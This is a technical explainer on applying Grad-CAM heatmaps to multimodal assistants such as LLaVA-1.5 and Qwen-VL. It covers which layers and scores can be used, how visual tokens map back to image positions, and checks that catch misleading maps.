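# Choosing target layers and logits when applying Grad-CAM to multimodal assistants

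## What does Grad-CAM compute, and where can it be applied in a multimodal assistant?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining an output of a neural network that takes images as input. It produces a heatmap to lay over the image, and the bright regions are meant to be the ones that raised the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional networks, which were then the standard image classifiers. Researchers have since applied it to many other networks, including multimodal assistants such as LLaVA, which take an image and a question and write an answer.

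Making a Grad-CAM map requires choosing a target layer, whose internal values go into the map, and a target score, the single number that the map explains. In a classifier, users usually choose the last convolutional layer and the score of one class. An assistant has dozens of layers of several kinds, and its answer may contain hundreds of words or word pieces, each with its own scores, so "a Grad-CAM map of LLaVA" could refer to many different maps.

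### The original formula

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each number in a channel is an activation, which measures how strongly one learned pattern (an edge in an early layer, perhaps an ear or a wheel in a late one) is present at one place in the image. The end of the network turns the last stack into one score per class.

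Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the raw score of class $c$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score would rise if that one activation rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ positions of the grid, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

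It then adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. Regions with negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture, and without the ReLU the maps located the named object less well. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the classifiers VGG and AlexNet, so users enlarge it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. They chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because later layers respond to more meaningful patterns but the final, fully connected layers don't preserve position.

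A small case is easy to work by hand. Take a layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and write $G^k$ for the gradients of the class score in channel $k$:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients in channel 1 add up to 4, so its weight is 4/4 = 1. Those in channel 2 add up to −2, so its weight is −0.5. The weighted sum and the final map are

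$$1\cdot A^1-0.5\cdot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;L=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The map peaks in the top right corner.

### Two maps under one name

The peak of 4 in the top right cell is suspicious. It comes from a large activation in channel 1, but the gradient there is zero, so a small change in that activation would not change the score. Channel 1's weight comes entirely from the gradient at the top left cell, and the averaging step applied that weight to every cell.

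The alternative is to skip the averaging, multiply each activation by its own gradient, and sum over channels:

$$E=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k G^k\odot A^k\Big)=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. The same activations and gradients now light up the left column instead of the right, and the two maps have no bright cell in common.

If the class score is a weighted sum of the eight activations, with the gradients as the weights, then the score is 6, and the second map splits it exactly into 4 from the top left and 2 from the bottom left. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proved this in general for networks in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. They named the unaveraged map HiResCAM, and found that on photographs the ordinary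 Grad-CAM map was often bigger and rounder than the model's computation justified. The two formulas agree when the gradient is the same at every position of a channel, as it is in networks that average each channel over the grid just before the final layer. Grad-CAM was developed from this design.

The proof holds only when a single linear layer connects the map to the score. A target layer inside an assistant may have thirty or more nonlinear layers after it, so neither formula has that guarantee there.

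We call a map channel-pooled if it averages gradients into channel weights, and elementwise if it multiplies each activation by its own gradient. We use separate terms because the literature uses "Grad-CAM" inconsistently. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found several papers that apply gradients directly to individual values, without averaging them into channel weights, and still call the result Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM-style.

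### From an image to a word in LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) is a convenient example because it is simple and its weights are public. It consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this design typical of current multimodal models.

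LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. The encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector (a list of numbers). *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives its full name as CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, where 14 is the patch size in pixels and 336 is the width and height of the input image. Since 336/14 = 24, the patches form a 24 by 24 grid, 576 in all. The vectors then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each patch's vector using information from the other patches. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the encoder's output as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

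The projector converts these vectors to the language model's width, which is 5,120 numbers in the larger version of LLaVA-1.5. The original LLaVA did this with a single matrix, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes. Liu and colleagues later replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and got better results. Both versions process each vector separately, so the projector outputs 576 vectors, called visual tokens, in the same order as its 576 inputs. Token 25 still corresponds to the first patch of the second row, so a list of 576 values can be arranged back into a picture. Some other assistants reduce the number of vectors at this step. In the lightweight models studied in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), the projector usually outputs a quarter as many vectors as it receives, so a map computed after the projector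 has a quarter as many cells.

The language model is Vicuna, which has 32 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Its input is a single sequence. *V-ITI* (2025) gives the standard order as fixed system text, then the visual tokens, then the user's instruction. Text tokens are words or pieces of words, each with a vector of the same width as a visual token. The same layers then process image and text together.

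At each position in the sequence the model holds a vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, write the update as

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and $f^{(l)}$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The language model's causal mask restricts each position's attention to itself and earlier positions. The answer comes after the image in the sequence, so information about the image can reach it.

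### Logits, softmax and log-probabilities

After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix $U$ with one column for every token in the vocabulary (most implementations normalise the hidden state first). The result, $z = U^{\top} r^{(L)}$ for a model with $L$ layers, is a list of raw scores called logits, one per vocabulary token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

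$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},\qquad \log p_v = z_v-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The second expression is the log-probability of token $v$. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, with logits of 2 for "red", 1 for "yellow" and 0 for "blue". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the log-probability of "red" is about −0.41. If the logit of "yellow" rises to 2 while the logit of "red" stays at 2, the probability of "red" falls to about 0.47. Because a token's log-probability depends on the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary, its gradient differs from that of the token's own logit.

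The model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution. It appends this token to the sequence and runs again to get the next. A twenty-token answer involves twenty lists of logits, each of which depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with conventional vision models, which produce a single output, and warns that earlier tokens can interfere with the explanation of later ones.

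Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEX-AR* that the hidden states at the visual tokens stay fixed throughout generation, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting them. Two maps from the same layer, one for the third word of an answer and one for the tenth, therefore combine identical activations, and any difference between them comes from the gradients.

### The candidate layers and scores

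To apply the formula to a transformer, a user treats each of the 576 image positions as a cell of the grid and each coordinate of the vector as a channel. Unlike an elementwise map, a channel-pooled map averages the gradients over the image positions. Both give 576 values, which the user arranges in a 24 × 24 grid and enlarges to the size of the image. Wall and colleagues object that this analogy is weaker than it looks, because Grad-CAM relies on each channel representing a visual pattern with a location, and a coordinate of a transformer's vector need not represent one. They conclude that the name "Grad-CAM" no longer identifies a single procedure, but not that the method is unusable on transformers.

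In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the obvious target layers are the outputs of the 24 encoder layers, the output of the projector, and the hidden states at the visual tokens after each of the 32 language-model layers. That makes 57 places, though not all receive a usable gradient from the answer. Each layer also has internal stages; Wall and colleagues list six within a standard transformer layer, including the normalised input, the attention weights and the output of the feed-forward network. For a 12-layer vision transformer with no language model attached, they count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM-style maps of one image and one class.

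Published studies of assistants take gradients at quite different places. *SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a test of vision-language models on surgical images, uses the last layer of LLaVA's language model. Bousselham and colleagues differentiate with respect to the attention weights between the last position and the visual tokens, and sum the results over all layers and attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer).

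Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, noted that the score $y^c$ could be any differentiable output, and they tried two that resemble those of an assistant. For a captioning model, they differentiated the log-probability of the whole caption. For a model that answered questions by choosing from a fixed list of about a thousand answers, they used the score of one answer. In one example, they kept the same image and the same question about the colour of a fire hydrant, and changed only the target answer. The map centred on the red lower part for "red", on the yellow cap for "yellow", and on the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

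For a current assistant the candidates include:

- the logit of one answer token, which Cheng and colleagues used;
- the probability of a token, the basis of LLaVA-CAM, a Grad-CAM variant from Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *From Redundancy to Relevance*;
- the log-probability of a token, or the sum of log-probabilities over several tokens. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) sums over those tokens whose likelihood depends most on the image;
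- the difference between two logits, such as "red" minus "yellow";
- a logit computed early, by applying the output matrix $U$ to the hidden state of an intermediate layer, as Bousselham and colleagues do.

A token is often only part of a word, which complicates all of these. In the surgical answers that Cheng and colleagues examined, "gr" was a piece of "grasper" and "yst" a piece of "cystic", so a user who wants a map for "grasper" has to decide which piece or combination of pieces to differentiate.

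### Who can make such a map

Every version of Grad-CAM needs the activations at the target layer and the gradient of the score with respect to them. Getting both requires running the model with access to its weights. A hosted service that returns only text, or text with token probabilities, provides neither, so outsiders can apply Grad-CAM only to open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can apply it internally.

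Methods that treat the model as a black box avoid this requirement but take more computing time. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, which divides the image into regions and searches for those that make the chosen tokens more likely when present and less likely when removed. Ranking $N$ regions takes $N(N+1)/2$ runs of the model, or 2,080 runs for 64 regions. On captions from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE took 258 seconds per explanation and used 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, while LLaVA-CAM took 15 seconds and used 37 gigabytes. EAGLE still needs the probability of a prescribed answer for each altered image, which many hosted services do not provide, and Chen and colleagues ran their tests on open models.

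## Which layers can carry a gradient from the answer back to a place in the image?

Even in an open-weight model, only some layers can produce a Grad-CAM map of the image. The target layer's activations at the image positions must be able to affect the target score, or their gradients will be zero and the map will be blank. Each of those positions must also correspond to a known part of the image, or the values can't be arranged into a correct map.

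Users tend to notice when the first condition fails, because the map is empty. When the second fails, the map can look normal even though its bright regions are in the wrong places.

### The last layer of the language model

By analogy with a classifier, the last layer of the language model looks like the natural choice in an assistant. Its output cannot work. Take the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 language-model layers, and let $T$ be the last position in the sequence, where the model computes the logits for the next token. If $u$ is the column of the output matrix that belongs to the chosen token, the logit of that token is

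$$y = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}\big(r^{(32)}_T\big)$$

Here "norm" is the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state at one position using only the numbers at that position. The hidden states of the visual tokens do not appear in the formula, so for every visual token $i$

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial r^{(32)}_i}=0$$

The log-probability of a token and the difference between two logits have the same zero gradient, because both depend on the same single hidden state. Summing the scores of several answer tokens also gives zero gradient, because all of their logits come from positions after the image.

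The input to layer 32 does have a gradient at the visual tokens, because attention in that layer still brings information from them to position $T$. In each attention head, every position $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both computed from its hidden state, and position $T$ has a query $q_T$. The head's output at $T$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$a_T=\sum_{i\le T} w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=\frac{q_T\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}$$

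where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Write $g$ for the gradient of the score with respect to $a_T$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_i}=w_i\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i}=w_i\;g\cdot(v_i-a_T)$$

The first expression describes the path through the values, where changing a visual token's value changes the score in proportion to the attention the token receives. The second describes the path through the keys, where changing the attention a token receives changes the score if the token's value is better or worse for the score than the average. Suppose two visual tokens each get half the attention, with $g\cdot v_1=4$ and $g\cdot v_2=0$. Then $g\cdot a_T=2$, and the gradients with respect to $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 1 and −1. The second token has a negative gradient, although its value adds nothing to the score, because any extra attention to it is taken from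 the first.

The deepest whole-layer output that a user can target is the output of layer 31, which is the input to layer 32. Inside layer 32, the normalised input, the keys and the values at the visual tokens still have gradients, but the feed-forward network's output at those tokens does not. Naming only "the last layer", as Cheng and colleagues do for LLaVA, does not specify which of these they used.

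Code that averages gradients over the whole sequence, text included, to get its channel weights can hide the zero gradient at the visual tokens. The gradient at position $T$ is not zero, so the weights aren't either, and multiplying them by the visual tokens' activations produces a heatmap. The heatmap shows how well each visual token's hidden state aligns with the direction that would raise the score at position $T$. It may look sensible, but replacing all of those hidden states with noise would not change the answer.

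### Unused layers in the vision encoder

In LLaVA-1.5, too, the last layer of the vision encoder cannot serve as a target. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and maintains the Transformers library for running them, has a copy of the released configuration, *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*. It sets the feature layer to −2, the second from the end of the encoder's 24 layers. Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *LLaVa*, lists the same default. The projector therefore receives the output of layer 23, and layer 24 has no path to the answer.

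Whether layer 24 exists depends on the software. vLLM, another library for running models, builds the encoder only up to the deepest layer that the projector uses, so it has no layer 24. Software that computes layer 24 discards the result. Programmers usually collect activations and gradients with a hook, a function that runs whenever a given layer runs. If the software discards layer 24's output, a hook there records activations but never receives a gradient.

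Of the 57 candidate places in the 7-billion-parameter model, then, two drop out: encoder layer 24 and the output of language-model layer 32.

The choice of layer 23 has some experimental support. In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small LLaVA-style models on each of the 24 layers of the same CLIP encoder. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, the model that used layer 23 scored 33.7 and the one that used layer 24 scored 30.6. They attribute the gap to the way CLIP's training shapes its final layer. Other developers choose differently, so the user has to look up the layer for each model. Versions 1.2 and 1.5 of the 6-billion-parameter InternVL use the final encoder layer, while other models in that series use the fourth from the end, so their last three layers receive no gradient.

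CLIP's encoder also has a 577th vector, the class token, which summarises the whole image and has no location. LLaVA-1.5 drops it before the projector. Under the configuration's "default" strategy, vLLM's code keeps one vector fewer than the encoder outputs. This breaks a variant of Grad-CAM that people use on vision transformers that classify images. Wall and colleagues describe this variant, which takes the channel weights from the class token's gradient alone. That makes sense in a classifier that reads its prediction from the class token and whose patch gradients nearly vanish at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.5, the patches have gradients at layer 23 but the class token has none, so the variant gives a blank map. At layer 22 and earlier, the class token has a gradient because the patches can still attend to it in the next layer, but that gradient measures only the token's indirect influence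 through the patches.

### Gradients need a pass over the finished answer

Grad-CAM can't get gradients from a call to `generate`, the usual way to produce an answer in Transformers, because that function switches off gradient recording to save memory.

Turning gradient recording back on during generation would not be enough, because generation code saves time by caching the keys and values of earlier positions. According to Hugging Face's documentation, users who pass in such a cache should supply only the tokens that the model has not yet processed. At the tenth step, a hook on a language-model layer would therefore record only the newest token and no visual tokens.

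To get gradients for a generated answer, the user can generate it as usual, append it to the prompt, and run the whole sequence through the model once more with gradient recording on and the cache off. Because of the causal mask, each position gets the same hidden state as it did during generation, apart from rounding. This pass gives the logits for every answer token, and the user can then differentiate any score of interest.

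The logits that predict a token come from the position before it, so it is easy to be off by one. If the prompt, including the visual tokens, takes up 600 positions, the third answer token is at position 603 and its logits come from position 602. A user who takes the logits from position 603 gets a map for the fourth token.

Gradient recording must also start early enough. Some code turns it off while the vision encoder runs, because the developers trained only the later parts of the model. No gradient then reaches any encoder layer, but the user can still make maps from the projector onwards.

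### Merged and reordered patches

The second condition is easy to meet in LLaVA-1.5, because its visual tokens keep the number and order of the image patches, but it is harder to meet in many newer models.

Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, merges each 2 by 2 block of patches into one visual token. vLLM's code for the model divides the number of patches by the square of the merge size to get the number of visual tokens. Since a patch is 14 pixels wide, a token covers 28 by 28 pixels, and an image of 336 by 336 pixels gives 144 visual tokens. Merging only makes the map coarser. Each token still corresponds to one known square of the image, so the user can arrange the values in a 12 by 12 grid.

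The order of patches inside the encoder is harder to handle. To save computation, most of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder layers restrict attention to windows of the image, and the code reorders the sequence so that patches from the same window are adjacent. In a version of the code on Hugging Face, the function `get_window_index` computes this order, using a default window 112 pixels wide, or 8 by 8 patches. In the 336-pixel image, the first 64 encoder positions therefore come from the top left window, and position 65 is the first patch of the next window, in row 1, column 9. Filling the grid row by row, as for LLaVA-1.5, would wrongly put that patch in row 3, column 17.

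The software restores the row-by-row order only after it has merged the patches. In Transformers, this reordering happens just outside the merging module. A hook on that module collects the tokens in window order, while a hook on the output of the whole vision encoder collects them row by row. Both give 144 values, so confusing them raises no error.

### Tiles, thumbnails and markers

Some encoders accept only one image size. InternVL3.5 cuts a larger image into tiles of that size, processes them in parallel, and adds a thumbnail, a shrunken copy of the whole image. The visual tokens arrive tile by tile. Suppose that two tiles, $a$ and $b$, lie side by side and each has 2 by 2 tokens. The sequence is $a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4,b_1,b_2,b_3,b_4$, and the correct arrangement is the first of these two:

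$$\begin{pmatrix}a_1&a_2&b_1&b_2\\a_3&a_4&b_3&b_4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}a_1&a_2&a_3&a_4\\b_1&b_2&b_3&b_4\end{pmatrix}$$

A plain row-by-row reshape gives the second, which has the right number of rows and columns but half of its values in the wrong place.

The thumbnail adds a further difficulty because every part of the image appears twice. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* rebuilt the grid for InternVL3.5 from eight tiles and discarded the thumbnail. That was reasonable for testing what information the activations contain, but it could make a Grad-CAM map misleading. If the model recognised a bus mainly from the thumbnail, the tiles might show only weak gradients, and the map would suggest that the bus hardly mattered. It is safer to make a separate map for the thumbnail and look at both.

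LLaVA-1.6 uses tiles too. Its configuration on Hugging Face lists five layouts of two to four tiles. The shape of the grid therefore depends on the shape of the image, and code that assumes a 24 by 24 grid no longer works.

Some models also insert markers between the visual tokens. For Mistral's Pixtral, vLLM's code puts a break token after each row of the image and an end token after the last row. A grid of 3 rows and 4 columns takes up 15 positions, but only 12 hold image content. If the user maps all 15 back to the grid, each row shifts one cell further than the row above, and a vertical object looks slanted. Selecting positions by the image token's ID avoids this.

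For video, a model may also merge features over time. Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, merges patches in its projector and pools features across frames, according to vLLM. After the pooling, each cell of the map still corresponds to a place in the picture, but it covers several frames, and the map can't separate them.

### Projectors and language models without an image grid

In all of these designs, each visual token comes from a known area of the image, even if finding that area takes some care. Query-based projectors remove that link. The best-known is the Q-Former, introduced with the vision-language model BLIP-2. It has 32 learned vectors, called queries, which each gather information from all the patches through attention. The 32 outputs go to the language model in place of the patches. The gradient flows through the Q-Former, so the first condition holds. But no output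 corresponds to a particular area of the image, so a map made from the 32 outputs wouldn't show where in the image the evidence for an answer lies.

The original Qwen-VL also has a query-based projector, which turns every image into 256 vectors, according to vLLM's code. Each vector can draw on the whole image, but because 256 values fit into a 16 by 16 square, they are easy to mistake for a spatial map. The square can be read as a map of the image only if a test shows that each vector depends mostly on one place.

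The loss of position may affect the model as well as the Grad-CAM map. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* cites a 2024 study by Pantazopoulos and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on the outputs of two projectors based on the Q-Former and found that neither preserved fine spatial detail. For Grad-CAM, the solution is a target layer before the queries. The encoder's output still has one vector per patch, and its gradient includes everything that passes through the Q-Former.

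Other assistants, such as Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, have no visual tokens in the text sequence. Extra cross-attention layers inside the language model let each text position draw on the image features, which stay in a separate list. The language model's hidden states therefore correspond only to text positions, so no subset of them can be arranged into a map of the image.

Wall and colleagues found two stages of a cross-attention layer that keep the image's layout. The first is the normalised image features that enter the layer, and the second is the attention weights, which form a table with one row per text token and one column per image patch. Everything computed later in the layer has one vector per text token. The image features give a single map for the chosen score, while the attention weights give a separate map for each text token. They warn that in the later layers the gradient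 can vanish for every text token except the one from which the model reads its prediction. The same thing happens at the end of LLaVA's language model.

If several cross-attention layers use the same image features, a hook inside one layer receives only the gradient that flows back through that layer. A hook on the shared features, before they branch, receives the sum from all of them.

### Models that use several encoder layers

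The models described so far have one route from the encoder to the language model, but some developers combine several encoder layers because early layers retain fine detail that later ones lose. *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) added a module to LLaVA-1.5 that weights the layers according to the user's instruction, without increasing the number of visual tokens. Chen, Lin and colleagues combined one shallow, one middle and one deep group of layers with a single linear layer, and outperformed the single-layer model on 9 of 10 datasets. In designs like these, all the image information still passes through one tensor (an array of activations) that holds the combined features. Targeting that tensor covers all the image evidence, whereas targeting the last encoder layer covers only part of it.

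Qwen3-VL has no such meeting point before the language model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* describes the 2-billion-parameter version, in which the outputs of encoder layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 go through four separate projectors. The output of the last projector becomes the visual tokens. The language model adds the other three outputs to the hidden states at the same positions in its first few layers, a technique called DeepStack. After each encoder layer, the code in vLLM's *qwen3 vl* checks whether the layer is on a list and, if so, sends a copy of its output to that layer's own projector.

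The list varies between models. A September 2025 blog post, *qwen3 vl*, gives the default as 8, 16 and 24. The code counts from zero, so these are the ninth, seventeenth and twenty-fifth layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, which also handles audio, adds features to the early hidden states in the same way, according to vLLM's *qwen3 omni moe thinker*. But vLLM's Qwen3-VL code first checks whether a configuration has such a list, so a user can't infer the design from the model family's name.

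For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a map from the last projector's output leaves out information that reached the language model by the other three routes. If the model identified a small road sign using detail from layer 6, the sign could be missing from the map. A map from encoder layer 18 covers the route through that layer's projector and the route through layers 19 to 24, but not the direct routes from layers 6 and 12.

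There are two ways to cover everything. One is to target encoder layer 6 or an earlier layer, since all four routes start from there. The drawback is that activations this early may say little about objects. When *Probing Visual Concepts* trained linear classifiers to detect a pedestrian or a traffic barrel from the activations, they did no better than chance in the first encoder layers and came close to perfect accuracy only in the middle-to-late ones. The other way is to compute an elementwise map for each projector and add the four together before the ReLU:

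$$E=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m\in\{6,12,18,24\}}\;\sum_k G^{(m)}_k\odot P^{(m)}_k\Big)$$

where $P^{(m)}$ is the output of the projector attached to layer $m$ and $G^{(m)}$ is its gradient. The sum is legitimate because the four outputs share one grid and all the gradients belong to the same score. Adding finished heatmaps would not be, because most software rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which erases the difference between a strong route and a weak one.

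### Two quick checks

Both conditions take little computation to test before anyone interprets a map. The first test is to compute the gradient's size (its norm) at the image positions only. Including the text positions could hide a missing image gradient, since the output of the last language-model layer has a large gradient at position $T$ and none at the visual tokens. The test must also come before any rescaling, which can amplify rounding noise into a colourful map.

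In PyTorch, a missing gradient (`None`) usually means that the layer has no recorded path to the score, as with LLaVA-1.5's encoder layer 24. An array of exact zeros usually means that the layer is connected to the score but those positions are not. Zeros can also come from rounding, because users often load models in 16-bit precision, which rounds numbers below about 0.00000003 to zero. If the zeros disappear in 32-bit precision, the layer is usable.

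You can test the second condition with a plain grey image and a white square the size of one cell painted on it. You run the model on the image with and without the square, measure how much the activations at the target layer change at each position, and arrange these changes into a grid with the same code that makes the heatmap. The largest change should appear where the square is and move one cell to the right when the square does. If it jumps across the grid, the sequence is probably in window or tile order. If it drifts sideways as the square moves down, the code has probably included row markers. If the change spreads over the whole grid wherever the square is, the positions may have no fixed place in the image, as with a Q-Former. Attention also spreads changes between patches, so the result is clearest in early layers or at the projector.

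The test is worth repeating on a wide image, because the software may crop or pad the picture before the encoder receives it. Hugging Face notes that its version of LLaVA-1.5 matches the original model's logits only if the user turns padding on. With padding, a 1920 by 1080 pixel photograph fills 13.5 of the grid's 24 rows, and the rest is border. Without padding, the software crops the photograph to a central square, removing 420 pixels from each side. In either case, stretching the 24 by 24 map over the original photograph will misplace the bright regions, even if every token is in the right order.

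## What does a map from the vision encoder or the projector show?

In LLaVA-1.5, the usable target layers before the language model are the first 23 encoder layers and the output of the projector. A bright cell in a map from any of them means the vector at that position scored highly. The pixels there may not have mattered, because the vector may hold information from elsewhere in the image.

### The question enters only through the gradient

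In most assistants, the vision encoder processes the image without seeing the question. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard design and gives InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Meta's PerceptionLM as examples. The activations at an encoder layer or at the output of an ordinary projector are therefore the same whether the user asks about the dog or the fence in an image. The question and the chosen answer affect the map only through the gradient.

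This limits what a channel-pooled map can show. Write $a_i$ for the vector at patch $i$ and $\alpha$ for the list of channel weights. Before the ReLU, the value of the map at patch $i$ is

$$M_i=\alpha\cdot a_i$$

A channel-pooled map applies the same channel weights $\alpha$ to every patch, although $\alpha$ changes with the question. Two patches with identical vectors therefore get identical values, whatever the question. Suppose a photograph shows two similar cars and the user asks for the colour of the left one. A channel-pooled map can favour the left car only to the extent that the encoder has given the two cars different vectors. An elementwise map has the value $g_i\cdot a_i$ at patch $i$, where $g_i$ is the patch's gradient and $a_i$ is its vector, so it can separate the cars even if their vectors match.

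Questions about combinations of features raise a similar difficulty. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) made channel-pooled maps of CLIP on its own, using the match between an image and a text prompt as the target score. For a picture of coloured shapes and the prompt "a green circle", the map highlighted the green circle. For "a green square", which was not in the picture, it highlighted both the red square and the green circle. They interpret this as a failure by CLIP to bind colours to shapes, which may be right, but the formula could produce the same map for a model that binds them correctly. If the weights are high for both greenness and squareness, a patch with only one of the two will still be partly highlighted.

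A few models do feed the question to the encoder. Thirukovalluru and colleagues built one in which the image patches attend to the question in every encoder layer. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes another encoder that takes a text instruction. InstructBLIP gives the instruction to its Q-Former but not its vision encoder, so the question affects its projector outputs but not its encoder activations.

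### One photograph, 144 maps

Wall and colleagues showed how much the choice of layer and stage matters by mapping one photograph of a terrier in many ways. They used ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer that classifies images, and took the score of the dog's breed, which the model had identified correctly. In each layer they used six stages:

- the normalised input to attention
- the attention weights
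- the output of the individual attention heads
- the normalised input to the feed-forward network
- the output of the feed-forward network
- the output of the whole layer.

The channel weights came from either the average gradient over the patches or the gradient at the class token. Six stages, 12 layers and two weighting rules gave 144 maps, which were compared with the class token's raw attention in each layer.

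Some maps concentrated on the dog and others on its surroundings. A few looked almost inverted, with the dog dark and the background bright. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. Wall and colleagues use this example to illustrate ambiguity, not to rank the layers. The maps come from a single image, and a map can look plausible without showing what the model used.

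At the last layer, the maps weighted by the patches' gradients were nearly blank because this classifier uses only the class token to make its prediction.

That result does not apply to LLaVA-1.5, where every patch vector at layer 23 goes straight to the projector. The apparent advantage of intermediate layers may also be smaller there. In the classifier, late patch vectors can affect the score only through the few attention steps left before the class token is read. This may weaken their maps, but late patches in LLaVA-1.5 do not have this limit.

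The problem returns when people apply Grad-CAM to CLIP by itself, because CLIP also takes its image embedding from the class token. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues took activations and gradients from the encoder's final feed-forward layer. Weights averaged over the patches alone would be zero there, so they presumably included the class token in the average.

### What the encoder's layers represent

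Attention also mixes information between patches, so by layer 23 the vector at a patch of grass could hold information about the dog beside it. If the language model uses that information to write "dog", the map will correctly mark the grass vector as important, but a viewer will wrongly conclude that the model based the word on the grass.

In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined attention in the second-to-last layer of LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder. In the two heads they show, ordinary patches received attention mainly from their neighbours, while a few unusual patches received it from across the foreground or background. This suggests that much of the late mixing of information between patches is local, with some exceptions. It does not measure how much mixing had built up over the previous 22 layers.

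In *SPIDER*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared layers of the same kind of encoder by selecting the quarter of patches that received the most attention. Over 100 images, the coverage of key objects was 11% at layer 1, 30% at layer 12 and 16% at layer 24. They conclude that the middle layers focus more on objects. But if coverage means the share of the object that the selected patches include, a random quarter would score 25%, so layer 12 would be only slightly better than chance and the other two layers worse.

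Chen, Lin and colleagues trained an assistant on each of the 24 layers, using a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The assistants' scores, some of which are in the table, measure more directly what each layer contains. TextVQA tests reading, CVBench tests spatial relations and depth, and RefCOCO tests finding an object from a description.

| Encoder layer | TextVQA | CVBench | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
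| 1 | 8.0 | 40.1 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 16.6 | 41.8 | 11.2 |
| 17 | 28.3 | 47.3 | 18.5 |
| 18 | 31.4 | 47.3 | 17.0 |
| 19 | 18.3 | 45.7 | 18.2 |
| 23 | 33.7 | 44.3 | 17.1 |

Reading is best at layer 23, while both spatial tests do slightly better at layer 17. These small gaps may be unreliable, because the TextVQA score drops by 13 points between layers 18 and 19 and recovers to 32.1 at layer 20, which looks more like a problem with one training run than a property of the encoder. The more reliable finding is that the first 12 layers support reading and object-finding much less well than the later ones.

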